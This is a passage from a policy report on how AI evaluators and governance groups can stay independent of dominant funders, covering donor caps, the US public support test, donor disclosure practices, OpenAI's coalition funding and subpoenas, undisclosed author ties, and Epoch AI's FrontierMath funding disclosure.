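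An organization that gets half of its income from one donor still has a lot to lose if that donor leaves. Reserves soften the loss, and the organization can build them without refusing anyone's money. If it keeps a year's spending in the bank, it can run at full size for two years after the donor leaves. If the donor supplies 80 percent of its income, the same reserve lasts 15 months, which is long enough to publish a report the donor dislikes and look for other funders. A main donor that wanted its grantees to be independent could pay for the reserve itself.

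### The US public support test

The closest thing to a legal donor cap is the public support test in American tax law, which helps determine whether a charity counts as a public charity or a private foundation. Private foundations pay tax on their investment income and have to follow stricter rules. According to the IRS, the US tax agency, a charity passes the main version of the test if at least a third of its support over five years comes from the general public, governments and other public charities. Each donor's gifts, combined with those of close relatives and businesses the donor controls, count as public support only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support.

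A charity that receives $10 million over five years can therefore count up to $200,000 from each ordinary donor. The table shows a charity funded mainly by one foundation, first when the foundation gives directly and then when its money passes through a publicly supported charity.

| Source | Amount given | Counts if the foundation gives directly | Counts if it gives through a public charity |
|---|---|---|---|
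| One foundation | $7m | $0.2m | $7m |
| Two donors of $1m each | $2m | $0.4m | $0.4m |
| Twenty people giving $50,000 each | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Total | $10m | $1.6m (16%) | $8.4m (84%) |

With direct grants, public support is 16 percent, less than half the share the charity needs. If the money goes through the intermediary, the 2 percent limit no longer applies to it and public support rises to 84 percent, even though 70 percent of the charity's money still comes from the same foundation.

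The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) still applies the limit to money passed through an intermediary if the original donor "expressly or impliedly earmarked" it for the final recipient. Donor-advised funds are harder to deal with. JD Supra's *Donor-Advised Funds* describes a perceived loophole in which a grant from such a fund counts as coming from the charity that sponsors the fund. In *Notice 2017-73* (2017), the IRS said it was considering changing the public support calculation to stop people using these funds to avoid the private foundation rules.

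Moskovitz and Tuna's giving shows why the legal form of a grant is a poor guide to whose money it is. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* names several bodies that awarded the grants the organization recommended, including the Good Ventures Foundation, donor-advised funds and a public charity that housed funds from several donors. There are ordinary reasons for using several vehicles, but the choice can affect how a grant is counted. The 2 percent limit would apply to a grant from the foundation, while the couple's money might count in full if it came through one of the other bodies.

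The test has other gaps that matter for AI evaluators. It leaves out fees for work that serves a charity's purpose, unless almost all of the charity's support comes from such fees. An evaluator could earn half its revenue from testing one company's models and still pass based on its donations. Government grants count in full, so a charity funded entirely by grants from one American agency would score 100 percent.

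A charity can also exclude an "unusual" grant, meaning an unexpectedly large one from a disinterested donor attracted by the charity's public support. If the $7 million in the example qualified, the remaining total would be $3 million and the limit per donor $60,000. The 20 smaller donors would count in full and the two larger ones for $60,000 each, which makes $1.12 million, or 37 percent, so the charity would pass. But a main funder's regular grants would be hard to describe as unexpected.

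A charity that fails the one-third test can still qualify as a public charity if it has at least 10 percent public support, keeps seeking new public support, and has other facts in its favour, such as widely used research or a board that represents the public rather than its donors. The charity at 16 percent might therefore pass. New charities don't have to meet either threshold in their first five years if they can reasonably be expected to attract enough public support, and many AI governance groups are young. A charity that fails both tests for two consecutive years becomes a private foundation, but it may keep its dominant donor.

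Public charity status is weak evidence that an AI watchdog is independent, but one part of the tax test for that status is worth copying. The test counts relatives and the businesses they control as one donor because their interests are closely linked. An AI governance group could do the same for donors whose wealth depends on the same company.

### Five donors, one source of wealth

An evaluator that caps each donor at 25 percent of its income would comply if five donors each provided 20 percent. But if three of those donors held most of their wealth in the same AI company's shares, 60 percent of the evaluator's income would depend on that company.

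Assume that each of the three has 60 percent of its assets in the company, that the shares halve, and that the donors cut their grants in proportion to their losses. The evaluator loses 18 percent of its income:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.18

An evaluator that got 40 percent of its income from one donor with the same portfolio would lose only 12 percent of its income, although it would exceed the cap.

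The cap still limits the harm from offending one donor, even when splitting income among donors gives no protection against a falling share price. If one of the three donors withdrew over a report, the evaluator would lose 20 percent of its income rather than 60 percent, unless the other two followed.

Economists can express concentration as an effective number of donors, which is one divided by the sum of the donors' squared shares of income. Five equal donors give 1 ÷ (5 × 0.04), or 5. If the three linked donors count as one, the sum of squares is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44, and the effective number falls to about 2.3. An organization could publish both numbers without revealing how much any particular donor gave.

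Two of the funders that GovAI named for 2025, Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, distribute money from early Anthropic investors. They make funding decisions separately, so GovAI is better off than if either funded it alone, but a large fall in Anthropic's value could hurt both funders.

Donors can also be linked by a shared adviser. Coefficient Giving reported in 2025 that its partnerships team advised more than 20 individual donors giving significant amounts to AI safety and security. Some may have made their money in shipping or software and have no stake in any AI developer, but several might still stop funding a grantee at the same time if Coefficient's staff lost confidence in it and told them so. Coefficient has argued that independent funders can correct its blind spots, and it was glad that another fund had backed technical safety work when Coefficient was slow to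 expand its own. New donors can correct those blind spots only if some of them get their advice elsewhere.

### Older foundations and governments

Older foundations are probably the best available source of new, independent funding because most of their wealth came from outside the AI industry. The foundations behind Humanity AI have the money, but they aren't always interested in testing models for dangerous abilities. A technical evaluator can attract such funders, as METR has. METR got its first large institutional funding through the Audacious Project, a collaborative funding initiative at the conference organization TED, and its supporters now also include the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. FAR.AI has also raised a large sum from several funders, as it announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

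Foundations that own no shares in AI companies can still be demanding. In OpenGlobalRights' *Funding and the digital rights nonprofit space part II*, most of the staff interviewed about their funders described negative experiences. Funders had limited their organizations' freedom to set objectives, manage budgets and hire whom they wanted. A small group that adds several such funders could face a separate set of demands from each. General support with few conditions would avoid much of this problem.

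Coefficient makes a different case for a wider range of funders, arguing that policy groups have more influence when their donors suit their political setting. A conservative group gains from recognizably conservative donors, and a group working in Brussels gains from European ones. Good Ventures may also be a poor fit for some conservative groups that Coefficient considers promising. Matching donors to the setting is good advice for winning over legislators, but it doesn't necessarily make a group more independent, because a conservative donor may expect conservative conclusions just as a technology investor may expect ones that favour technology.

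Governments can spend large sums without depending on any one company's shares. The UK's AI Security Institute is among METR's funders. But governments have their own reasons to want particular findings. A ministry that has just bought a company's model for its civil servants would rather hear that the model is safe. A government competing with China might prefer reports that are harsher on Chinese models than on its own country's. Elections can also change a programme's priorities or end it.

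The Future of Life Institute avoids these problems by refusing all government money. EDRi accepts money from EU institutions, but only for its core work or for projects it initiated, so officials can't commission the conclusions they want. An evaluator could also require that the funding agency not use the model under test or negotiate with its developer.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the new funder with the most obvious conflict. It holds 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake that made up most of its roughly $130 billion in assets at a time when all but one of its board members also sat on the company's board, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, says the link is an advantage because the company's success gives the foundation more to spend. But if the foundation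 funds an evaluator of OpenAI, bad news about the company reduces the funder's wealth and may embarrass the people who approve the evaluator's grants.

The foundation is legally a public charity, so it doesn't have to pay out 5 percent of its assets each year as private foundations generally do. That status could also let an evaluator count its unearmarked grants in full under the public support test, if the foundation qualifies as publicly supported in the sense the test requires. Oddly, one funder's grants would then be treated just like thousands of small gifts.

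Early evidence about how OpenAI treats its critics is mixed. In December 2025 its foundation announced $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to more than 200 nonprofits. It gave $450,000 to PICO California, a community organizing network that belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of the company's critics. The grant placed no limits on advocacy beyond the ordinary legal ones, and PICO planned to stay in the coalition. But OpenAI also subpoenaed several nonprofits, including coalition members, as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, seeking internal communications about their organizing and funding. Some advocates saw this as intimidation.

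PICO's grant shows that the foundation will sometimes fund a critic. It is weaker evidence of how the foundation would treat evaluators, because a community group's criticism is unlikely to delay a product. A group that tests OpenAI's models should refuse the foundation's money as long as the two boards overlap and the foundation owns so much of the company. Groups that work on pandemic preparedness or job training have less reason to refuse it.

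### Small donors

A donor who gives $100 has almost no power over the recipient, so small gifts are the safest source of money, but it is hard to raise enough of them. Covering half of GovAI's 2025 spending of $11.9 million would take about 60,000 donors a year giving an average of $100 each. Epicenter.works tries to rely on small donations but still needs grants, public money and some company money. Digital rights groups like this one can at least appeal to anyone who dislikes surveillance, but few people will donate to a study of how well monitors catch misbehaving AI agents.

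Donors respond to frightening appeals, so an evaluator that relied on small gifts might be tempted to present an ambiguous result as a warning. That would also be a conflict of interest, although thousands of small donors can't coordinate a threat to withdraw their funding. Small gifts probably work best as a supplement that helps keep the largest donor's share below half of the evaluator's funding.

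### Money from the AI share listings

The largest new source of funding could be people who have grown rich from AI. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. It has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Before the listing, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported Berger's projection that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Most of that would go to other causes, but if 2 percent went to AI safety and governance, they would receive $800 million a year, not far below the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

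This would greatly reduce the field's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna but increase its dependence on AI companies' share prices. Stan argues that the budget for independent scrutiny of frontier AI increasingly rises and falls with the companies' valuations. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion by November 28. A 5% stake would have fallen from $88 billion to $50 billion. The shares had recovered by early December, but an evaluator can't hire and dismiss researchers that quickly.

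The field has counted on sudden wealth before. When the founder of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, became a major donor, Moskovitz felt that the field was finally gaining a wider range of funders. FTX collapsed in 2022, and the money disappeared. Anthropic is a much more substantial business, but FTX's collapse is a good reason not to treat pledged shares as income.

Anthropic's staff could also shape the field without anyone threatening a grantee. Employees who think the company is behaving responsibly will tend to fund work that helps it do so, such as better tests and safeguards, and fewer will fund groups that want it to stop training larger models. If thousands of employees gave this way, groups working on tests and safeguards would grow much faster than those opposed to larger models, even if every donor and grantee were sincere. But a company with more than 5,000 employees includes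 people with many different views, and some former employees are among its fiercest critics. Staff giving might turn out to be more varied than any single foundation's, though nobody can know until it begins.

METR's ban on gifts from frontier company employees would require it to turn down much of this money. But the ban would apparently allow a grant from a pooled fund that an employee had given to, if the fund's managers later chose METR on their own initiative. Such a grant is much better than a direct gift, since the employee can't threaten to withdraw it. It would still expose METR to Anthropic's share price if many of the fund's donors gave from Anthropic stock.

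Donors could remove most of this dependence by selling their shares before they give. Suppose an Anthropic co-founder sold $1 billion of stock, put the proceeds into a diversified endowment and handed control to trustees with no ties to AI companies. If the endowment spent 4 percent a year, it could fund evaluations indefinitely at about $40 million a year. Its grants would no longer depend on Anthropic's success, and the co-founder could not cancel them after a critical report. A shared assessment fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie proposed could receive such an endowment and would need less from the companies each year. But the trustees would be a new dominant funder, so the evaluators they supported would still need reserves and other donors.

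## What do public donor lists show, and what do they leave out?

An organization can cap donations, build reserves and turn down company money, but outsiders can verify very little of this unless it publishes who funds it. A useful donor list gives each donor's name and the amount, date and purpose of the gift. It includes fairly small gifts and names the main contributors to any pooled fund the money came through.

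Donors' names let a reader check whether they have an interest in the findings, and amounts show how much the organization would lose if a donor stopped giving. Dates matter because a $500,000 gift from an AI company's founder looks worse a month before a report on the company than six years before. The stated purpose shows whether the money was general support or payment for a particular study.

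### How five organizations score

Transparify has rated think tanks and other policy nonprofits more than 500 times. According to its *What do we rate?*, five stars go to organizations that publish each major funder's name, the exact amount and what it was for. Organizations that group donors into several size brackets get four. Transparify (2016) gave zero or one star to think tanks that withheld the names of some or all of their donors. An organization that gets more than 15 percent of its money from anonymous sources can earn at most three stars, and one whose information is over three years old gets none.

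Transparify last updated its ratings in 2018. The Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, has since built a Think Tank Funding Tracker covering 50 prominent American think tanks. The institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* explains the scoring. A think tank gets one star for publishing a donor list, one if the list has no anonymous gifts of $10,000 or more, and one for updating it every year. Publishing exact amounts earns two more stars, while using four or more funding ranges earns one. Eighteen of the 50 scored zero. Disclosure seems to be unusually poor in North America. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports that 35 percent of North American think tanks in a survey disclosed their funding, compared with 67 percent in Asia.

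The table compares three AI organizations with two mainstream think tanks. The Quincy Institute scored the think tanks. The AI organizations' scores are estimates, based on applying the institute's questions to what each organization publishes.

| | Names | Amounts | Dates | Purpose | Smallest gift listed | Source of pooled money | Quincy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Yes | Exact, with one missing | Month and year | Yes | $70,000 | Partly | 4 or 5 |
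| METR | Many, not all | No | No | No | Not stated | Names of funds only | 1 or 2 |
| FAR.AI (transparency page) | No | In tax filings | By tax year | No | None listed | No | 0 |
| Stimson Center | Yes | Exact in almost all cases | By fiscal year | Not scored | Not stated | Not scored | 5 |
| American Enterprise Institute | No | No | No | No | None listed | No | 0 |

Epoch AI has the best donor list of the three AI organizations. It publishes amounts and names some people who gave through donor-advised funds, including Jaan Tallinn. Coefficient Giving has supplied about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in listed donations since 2022, or 96 percent. The total leaves out smaller gifts, client fees and a Schmidt Sciences grant listed without an amount, but none of these is likely to change that share much.

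A high transparency score is not evidence of independence. The Quincy Institute counts the Berggruen Institute among the transparent think tanks, but all of Berggruen's money comes from one donor's trust.

Epoch's $70,000 threshold could leave out donors who give well over that amount in a year. Read literally, it applies to each donation, so someone could give $60,000 every quarter, or $240,000 a year, without being listed. Applying the threshold to each donor's yearly total would fix this. The amount itself is defensible for an organization of Epoch's size, since a single $69,000 gift would be about 0.25% of what Coefficient gave it in 2026.

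METR's public list names well over a dozen supporters but introduces the last few as examples of "many others". It doesn't show what share of METR's income comes from grants recommended by Tallinn's fund, and it omits the large RAND grant that Gyges reported. METR has said more about some grants in old announcements, but few readers will search for those.

Pooled funds are harder to deal with because a donor list can name the fund without naming its contributors. METR, for example, lists pooled funds from Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden but not who paid into them. Suppose a pooled fund gives an evaluator $3 million, and 40 percent of the fund's money came from one large shareholder in an AI company. The evaluator has in effect received $1.2 million from that shareholder, but its donor list shows only the fund. Transparify's *What is think tank transparency?* excludes opaque funders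 from its scope, so even a five-star list could omit the shareholder. An evaluator could ask every pooled fund to identify anyone who supplied more than a tenth of its money.

Mainstream think tanks also obscure who their large donors are or how much they gave. The Council on Foreign Relations lists corporate members in three ranges, the highest starting at $100,000, so a company that gave $10 million would look the same as one that gave $100,000. The Brookings Institution accepted just under $4 million from nine anonymous sources in 2023. LSE (2017) describes a more serious case, in which a leaked document revealed that the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank, had concealed Bahraini money that may have made up nearly half of its funding.

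Sometimes the public learns of a grant only because the donor chooses to announce it. The American Enterprise Institute published no donors when the Quincy Institute scored it, but the public knows it received one of OpenAI's 2026 policy grants because OpenAI named the recipients.

### What American tax filings show

Most American charities file a public annual return, Form 990, which shows their total income and how much of it came from contributions or investments. *We are committed to transparency* links to FAR.AI's returns for 2022 to 2024. Posting them is worthwhile, and Transparify considers tax filings only if an organization links to them from its own website. But the posted returns don't identify FAR.AI's donors.

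Charities report their larger donors to the tax authorities on an attachment called Schedule B. The basic threshold is $5,000 a year, but under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), a charity that passes the one-third public support test lists only donors who gave more than 2 percent of its contributions, if that is more than $5,000. A charity with $20 million in contributions would list donors of more than $400,000. The charity can remove donors' names and addresses from the public copy, but must leave the amounts unless these would clearly identify the donor.

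The public copy of Schedule B might show that one unnamed donor gave $8 million of that $20 million. If a foundation's published grants include $8 million to the same charity in the same year, that foundation is probably the donor. METR's website, by contrast, names donors but doesn't give amounts. Schedule B would not show that an AI company had paid for an evaluation, because fees for services don't count as contributions.

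Private foundations must make public their Schedule B, which lists their contributors. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* confirms that the public may also see any contributors named in a charity's application for tax exemption. FAR.AI has posted its application, which could identify early backers but not recent ones.

The rules are looser for advocacy groups organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which can do more political work than charities. Since May 2020 they have had to give the IRS only the amounts of donations, not the donors' names, according to Inside Political Law (2020). They must keep the names in case the IRS asks. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the agency explained an earlier version of this change by saying it didn't need the names for its work, removing them from public copies took time, and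 it might release some by accident. These concerns are reasonable for a tax collector, but the change means that nobody outside such a group routinely sees who funds it.

### A coalition that left out its sponsor

In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, merged two rival California ballot measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) announced the partnership. The measure would have required AI companies to check users' ages and banned advertising aimed at children, among other protections.

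The coalition that promoted these ideas was much less open about OpenAI's role. The San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI funded it entirely. According to a blog summary of the Standard's findings by Mysterium VPN, a software vendor, three OpenAI lawyers set up the coalition's political committee in January. Neither the coalition's homepage nor its membership page mentioned OpenAI. Emails to child safety groups in February described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense".

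After meeting opponents, the sponsors paused the ballot measure and turned to the state legislature. In March the coalition asked child safety groups to endorse a list of policy priorities. Some later said they hadn't known how deeply OpenAI was involved, and at least two withdrew, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. One nonprofit leader told the Standard that the discovery left "a very grimy feeling". Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* reports that OpenAI did not answer its request for comment before publication. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company pledged $10 million to promote the act.

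The local television station NBC Bay Area presented the relationship almost backwards. It reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*.

OpenAI's best defence is that its support for the ballot measure was already public and that the priorities were mild. The Standard itself called them "vague but fairly uncontroversial". But a group that signs a vague list lends its reputation to whatever the sponsor negotiates afterwards. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, had joined other advocates that month in urging OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure because it would limit families' ability to sue. A group that shared this objection could have helped OpenAI's lobbying without knowing it.

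A donor list on the coalition's website would have helped only those who looked for it. The emails asking groups for their endorsement should have named OpenAI as the funder, because that was when the groups had to decide whether to give it.

### Who funds Build American AI?

Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) group, so it doesn't have to name its donors. In August 2026 it said it had $50 million in the bank for a campaign in favour of data centres, according to *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026). The main known donors to its sister super PAC, Leading the Future, are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together.

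OpenAI tried to distance itself from the super PAC on June 1. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity, and that no outside political group represents its views.

A month earlier, however, Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, had texted a reporter that four separate entities funded him and "OpenAI is just one of them". Transformer published the exchange in *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Leamer also wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say", but that they dealt with the two men who run Leading the Future, which funds his group.

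Both organizations denied it. A spokesperson for Leading the Future told Transformer that neither the super PAC nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that the super PAC's two leaders made all the decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it. It acknowledged that its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had given advice when the super PAC was starting up, but said he had no current role.

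Leamer may have used "OpenAI" to mean Brockman. In that case, Brockman's money could have reached Build American AI through Leading the Future, and OpenAI's denial of any donation would still be literally true. That seems the most likely explanation, but it doesn't account for Leamer's remark that the corporate funders have a say. Build American AI could settle much of the dispute by publishing its donors, including the original sources of any money from Leading the Future. In its statement, OpenAI itself calls on advocacy groups to be honest about whom they represent, and the Campaign Legal Center wants stronger rules that would make such money easier to trace.

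Brockman has since told OpenAI's staff that he doesn't plan to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, calling it "so much of a distraction", according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026).

### OpenAI's subpoenas and donor privacy

OpenAI has also demanded to know who funds its critics. During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits in 2025, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One of them, Encode, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. The other six had no part in the case, according to Particle News.

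OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the aim was transparency about who funded the advocacy groups and whether these backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors" (The Decoder, *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*). That is a fair question, and critics ask a very similar one about METR's donors.

The subpoenas covered far more than that. Mowshowitz reproduces the full list of demands to Encode in *OpenAI #15*. One demand was for the names of every funder, with amounts and dates, which is roughly what Epoch publishes voluntarily. Another was for all documents and communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode was promoting while legislators debated it. Encode had three full-time employees. A sheriff's deputy served its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena at home as he sat down to dinner.

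Calvin called this intimidation, as did Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that received a similar subpoena. Johnston told OpenAI he would happily have answered a simple question about money from Musk. Fortune (2025) quotes him complaining that the company instead wanted, in practice, a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

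Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a routine part of litigation and that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. He called the request for "all" documents standard language that lawyers on both sides then narrow. According to The Decoder, he also said that OpenAI never opposed SB 53 and only offered comments on it.

The subpoenas produced little information. Calvin says Encode objected to handing over private communications and never heard back. Kwon says that Encode's lawyers denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, and that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered when evidence gathering ended. The groups denied receiving any money from Musk. OpenAI had suspected one of them partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. An elderly couple had named the company after the street's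 former name.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor quoted in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, pointed out that the groups would face large legal bills whether they complied with the subpoenas or fought them, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay. According to Particle News, some groups also said that insurers had turned them down. OpenAI may have sincerely suspected Musk, but a few narrow questions about money from Musk or Meta would have tested that suspicion at much lower cost. The groups' complaint about the scope of the subpoenas therefore seems justified, even if nobody can prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate them.

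American law gives donors some protection against compelled disclosure. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state their major donors' names, because the rule burdened freedom of association. Mowshowitz cites the decision in arguing against OpenAI's demands. Encode also has a practical reason to want this protection, because some of its donors at AI companies might stop giving if their employers could look them up.

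A general disclosure law would be harder to abuse than a subpoena because it would apply equally to a company's friends and critics, and it could require groups to disclose their funding without exposing private messages. The Quincy Institute wants Congress to make nonprofits that seek to influence policy name every corporate or government donor that gives more than $10,000. That rule would keep the names of Encode's individual donors private. But it would also leave out both the Brockmans' personal gifts and the grants from private foundations such as Good Ventures, which are among the most disputed sources of money in AI governance.

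An organization could voluntarily disclose more by naming everyone who supplies more than, say, 2 percent of its income and describing smaller donors with ties to AI companies without naming them. An entry such as "OpenAI employee, not an executive, $8,000" would reveal the conflict of interest without identifying the donor, at least at a company with thousands of staff. Transparify's 15 percent limit on anonymous money would be a sensible cap on the total from these unnamed donors, since otherwise a group could avoid naming its main backers by splitting their support among many employees.

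## Do authors and advisers disclose their ties to AI companies?

A donor list shows who funds an organization, but not the personal finances of the people who write its papers and sit on expert panels. Outsiders usually learn of a researcher's ties to AI companies only if the researcher discloses them, and in AI research many disclosures are missing or too vague to be useful.

### What a statement should cover

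A disclosure statement is a short note, usually at the end of a paper, listing interests that could have affected the authors' judgement. Medical journals have a standard form for it. For a paper about AI companies or the rules they face, it should cover six kinds of tie:

- Funding: who paid for the paper and for the authors' wider research, including free tokens and computing power.
- Employment: every current employer, and any others from the past few years.
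- Shares: stock, options and founders' stakes, including a spouse's.
- Consulting: the clients, the dates and the rough size of the fees.
- Unpaid roles: seats on advisory boards and similar posts.
- Job offers: any offer from, or talks with, a company that the paper could affect.

Suppose a law professor writes a paper arguing that governments should not license AI models. Her university paid for the work, so she can truthfully write that she received no outside funding for it. Last year she earned $40,000 advising one developer. She also holds options in a start-up that trains models and has begun discussing a job with a third company. A licensing law could cost all three companies money, but she would not have to disclose her ties to them in a statement that covers only the paper's funding.

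People often leave unpaid roles out of their disclosures because no money changes hands, but an advisory seat brings status and early information, and sometimes leads to a paid job. Talks about a future job are harder to declare because the author's current employer may not know about them. Co-authors could disclose that one of them is in talks with a named company without saying which one. This wouldn't conceal the identity of a sole author, who could instead wait to publish until the talks are over.

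*Safeguarding Scientific Integrity* (McIntosh and Hudson Vitale, 2023) quotes a much broader definition from the Committee on Publication Ethics, under which competing interests can also be intellectual, political or religious. Listing all of an author's beliefs would be tedious and not very informative. It seems enough to mention a belief when an author has formally acted on it, for example by campaigning for the bill that the paper assesses.

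A journal also has to check what people declare. McIntosh and Hudson Vitale examined a special issue on pregnancy and mental health, whose publisher had clear rules on conflicts. Nine of the issue's authors, editors and reviewers had ties to anti-abortion groups, and eight had not declared them. The two researchers found the ties by reading CVs, LinkedIn profiles and the groups' websites, which an editor could have done before publication. The journal later retracted one of the articles.

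### Company authors in language-processing research

Most papers in natural language processing, the field behind today's chatbots, are in one public archive, which makes the field unusually easy to study. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, downloaded 66,924 papers from this archive. They extracted the authors' affiliations and sorted them automatically, treating terms such as "GmbH" or "OpenAI" as signs of a company. The analysis left out about 12 percent of the papers, mostly because the affiliations were missing or garbled or the file contained a whole conference volume.

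Of the 58,687 papers that remained, 16,226 (27.65 percent) had at least one author at a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36 percent in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. It was highest at leading conferences, reaching 35 percent at EMNLP, compared with 18 percent at workshops. Only 1,574 papers had company authors alone, so about nine in ten papers with a company author also had an author from elsewhere.

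Bosten and Kleinberg count all 16,226 papers as having a conflict of interest, but stress that people with a conflict don't necessarily act on it. Their count is broad enough to cover a Google engineer who helps a university build a grammar checker for Finnish and has little reason to bias the results.

In another way the count is much too low, because it includes only ties that authors disclosed by listing their employer on the paper. The method can't detect a professor who consults for Meta, owns shares in a start-up or runs a laboratory on a Google grant. Abdalla and Abdalla could find some of these ties because they also searched CVs. So the study can show how closely the field works with industry but not how much its researchers leave out.

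The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, did not require a conflict-of-interest statement when Bosten and Kleinberg wrote their paper. They point out that the same researchers have to make one when they publish in journals. They propose a short statement or checkbox at submission, where authors would also give the nature of the conflict. This would take an author a few minutes. A checkbox alone would be nearly useless, though, because readers need to know which company is involved.

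### Five authors and a general disclaimer

Disclosure statements are especially important in policy papers because legislators may act on what they recommend. In September 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers published *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy*. They argued that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily.

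Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) pointed out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that five of the 17 had company ties the article did not disclose. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice-president for AI research. Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had together co-founded World Labs, Together AI, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl, all of which work on AI or data software. The article listed only their university posts, so Bosten and Kleinberg's method would have classified it as purely academic.

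In October 2024 the article's authors added a note that "several authors have unlisted affiliations" and that they were expressing personal views. The note helped little because it didn't identify who had the affiliations or with which companies, so a legislative aide would have had to look up 17 people to find out. It also didn't distinguish between an executive at Meta, which trains some of the world's largest models, and the co-founder of a small French software company.

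Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden", which implies a motive that they don't establish. Several of these people were well known as company founders, and a job at Meta would be hard to hide. Some of the article's advice also didn't suit the industry. Its five priorities included more transparency about how companies design and develop AI, and better tools for monitoring harm after release. But requiring a high standard of proof before strict regulation would have suited all the companies involved. Readers could reasonably have given that recommendation less weight if they had known about the ties.

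All five also co-wrote *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which returned to the subject in the journal *Science* in July 2025. According to its subtitle, policy must also "facilitate the generation of" evidence, which is close to what Casper and colleagues had argued. The byline again lists Li, Liang and Stoica under their universities. But *Science* asks every author for a separate declaration of competing interests, so a general disclaimer like the one from October 2024 would not satisfy its rules. Researchers who post articles on their own websites have no editor asking them for a declaration.

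### FrontierMath and the contract that hid its funder

The 17 authors were free to disclose their ties, but Epoch AI had signed a contract that barred it from disclosing who had paid for FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark.

In November 2024, Epoch announced FrontierMath, a benchmark to which more than 60 mathematicians had contributed. OpenAI had funded the work, but the first version of Epoch's paper didn't mention that. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25 percent on the benchmark, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised paper around the same time. Many of the mathematicians learned only then, or later, that OpenAI had funded the work.

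In January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to OpenAI's funding, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that not disclosing it earlier had been a mistake. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI until about the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI could also see a large fraction of the problems and solutions. Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on them, and held back some problems so that it could check the results itself.

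The mathematicians and the public had different reasons to want this information. Some mathematicians might have refused to help an AI company, or asked for more money. Readers of the o3 announcement needed to know that the company reporting the score had seen many of the answers. Even without training on the problems, a developer with the answers could try five versions of a system and publish only the best score. Comparing the scores on problems OpenAI had and had not seen is a good way to check whether access inflated the result. If a model scores 25 percent on the problems its developer has seen and 24 percent on the others, access probably made little difference, but a drop to 10 percent would be suspicious.

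Epoch AI now commits to "disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry", both of which its first paper omitted. It audited the benchmark's data for OpenAI in 2026. Other later work had different sponsors. Coefficient Giving paid $70,000 for improvements in March 2025, and Schmidt Sciences funded a pilot version made of unsolved problems.

Epoch's commitment includes no deadline for disclosing an agreement. The timing matters because Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding too late for contributors to act on it. Epoch could fix this by promising to tell contributors who is paying before they start work, and by turning down any contract that would prevent it from doing so.

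### The UN panel's unpublished declarations

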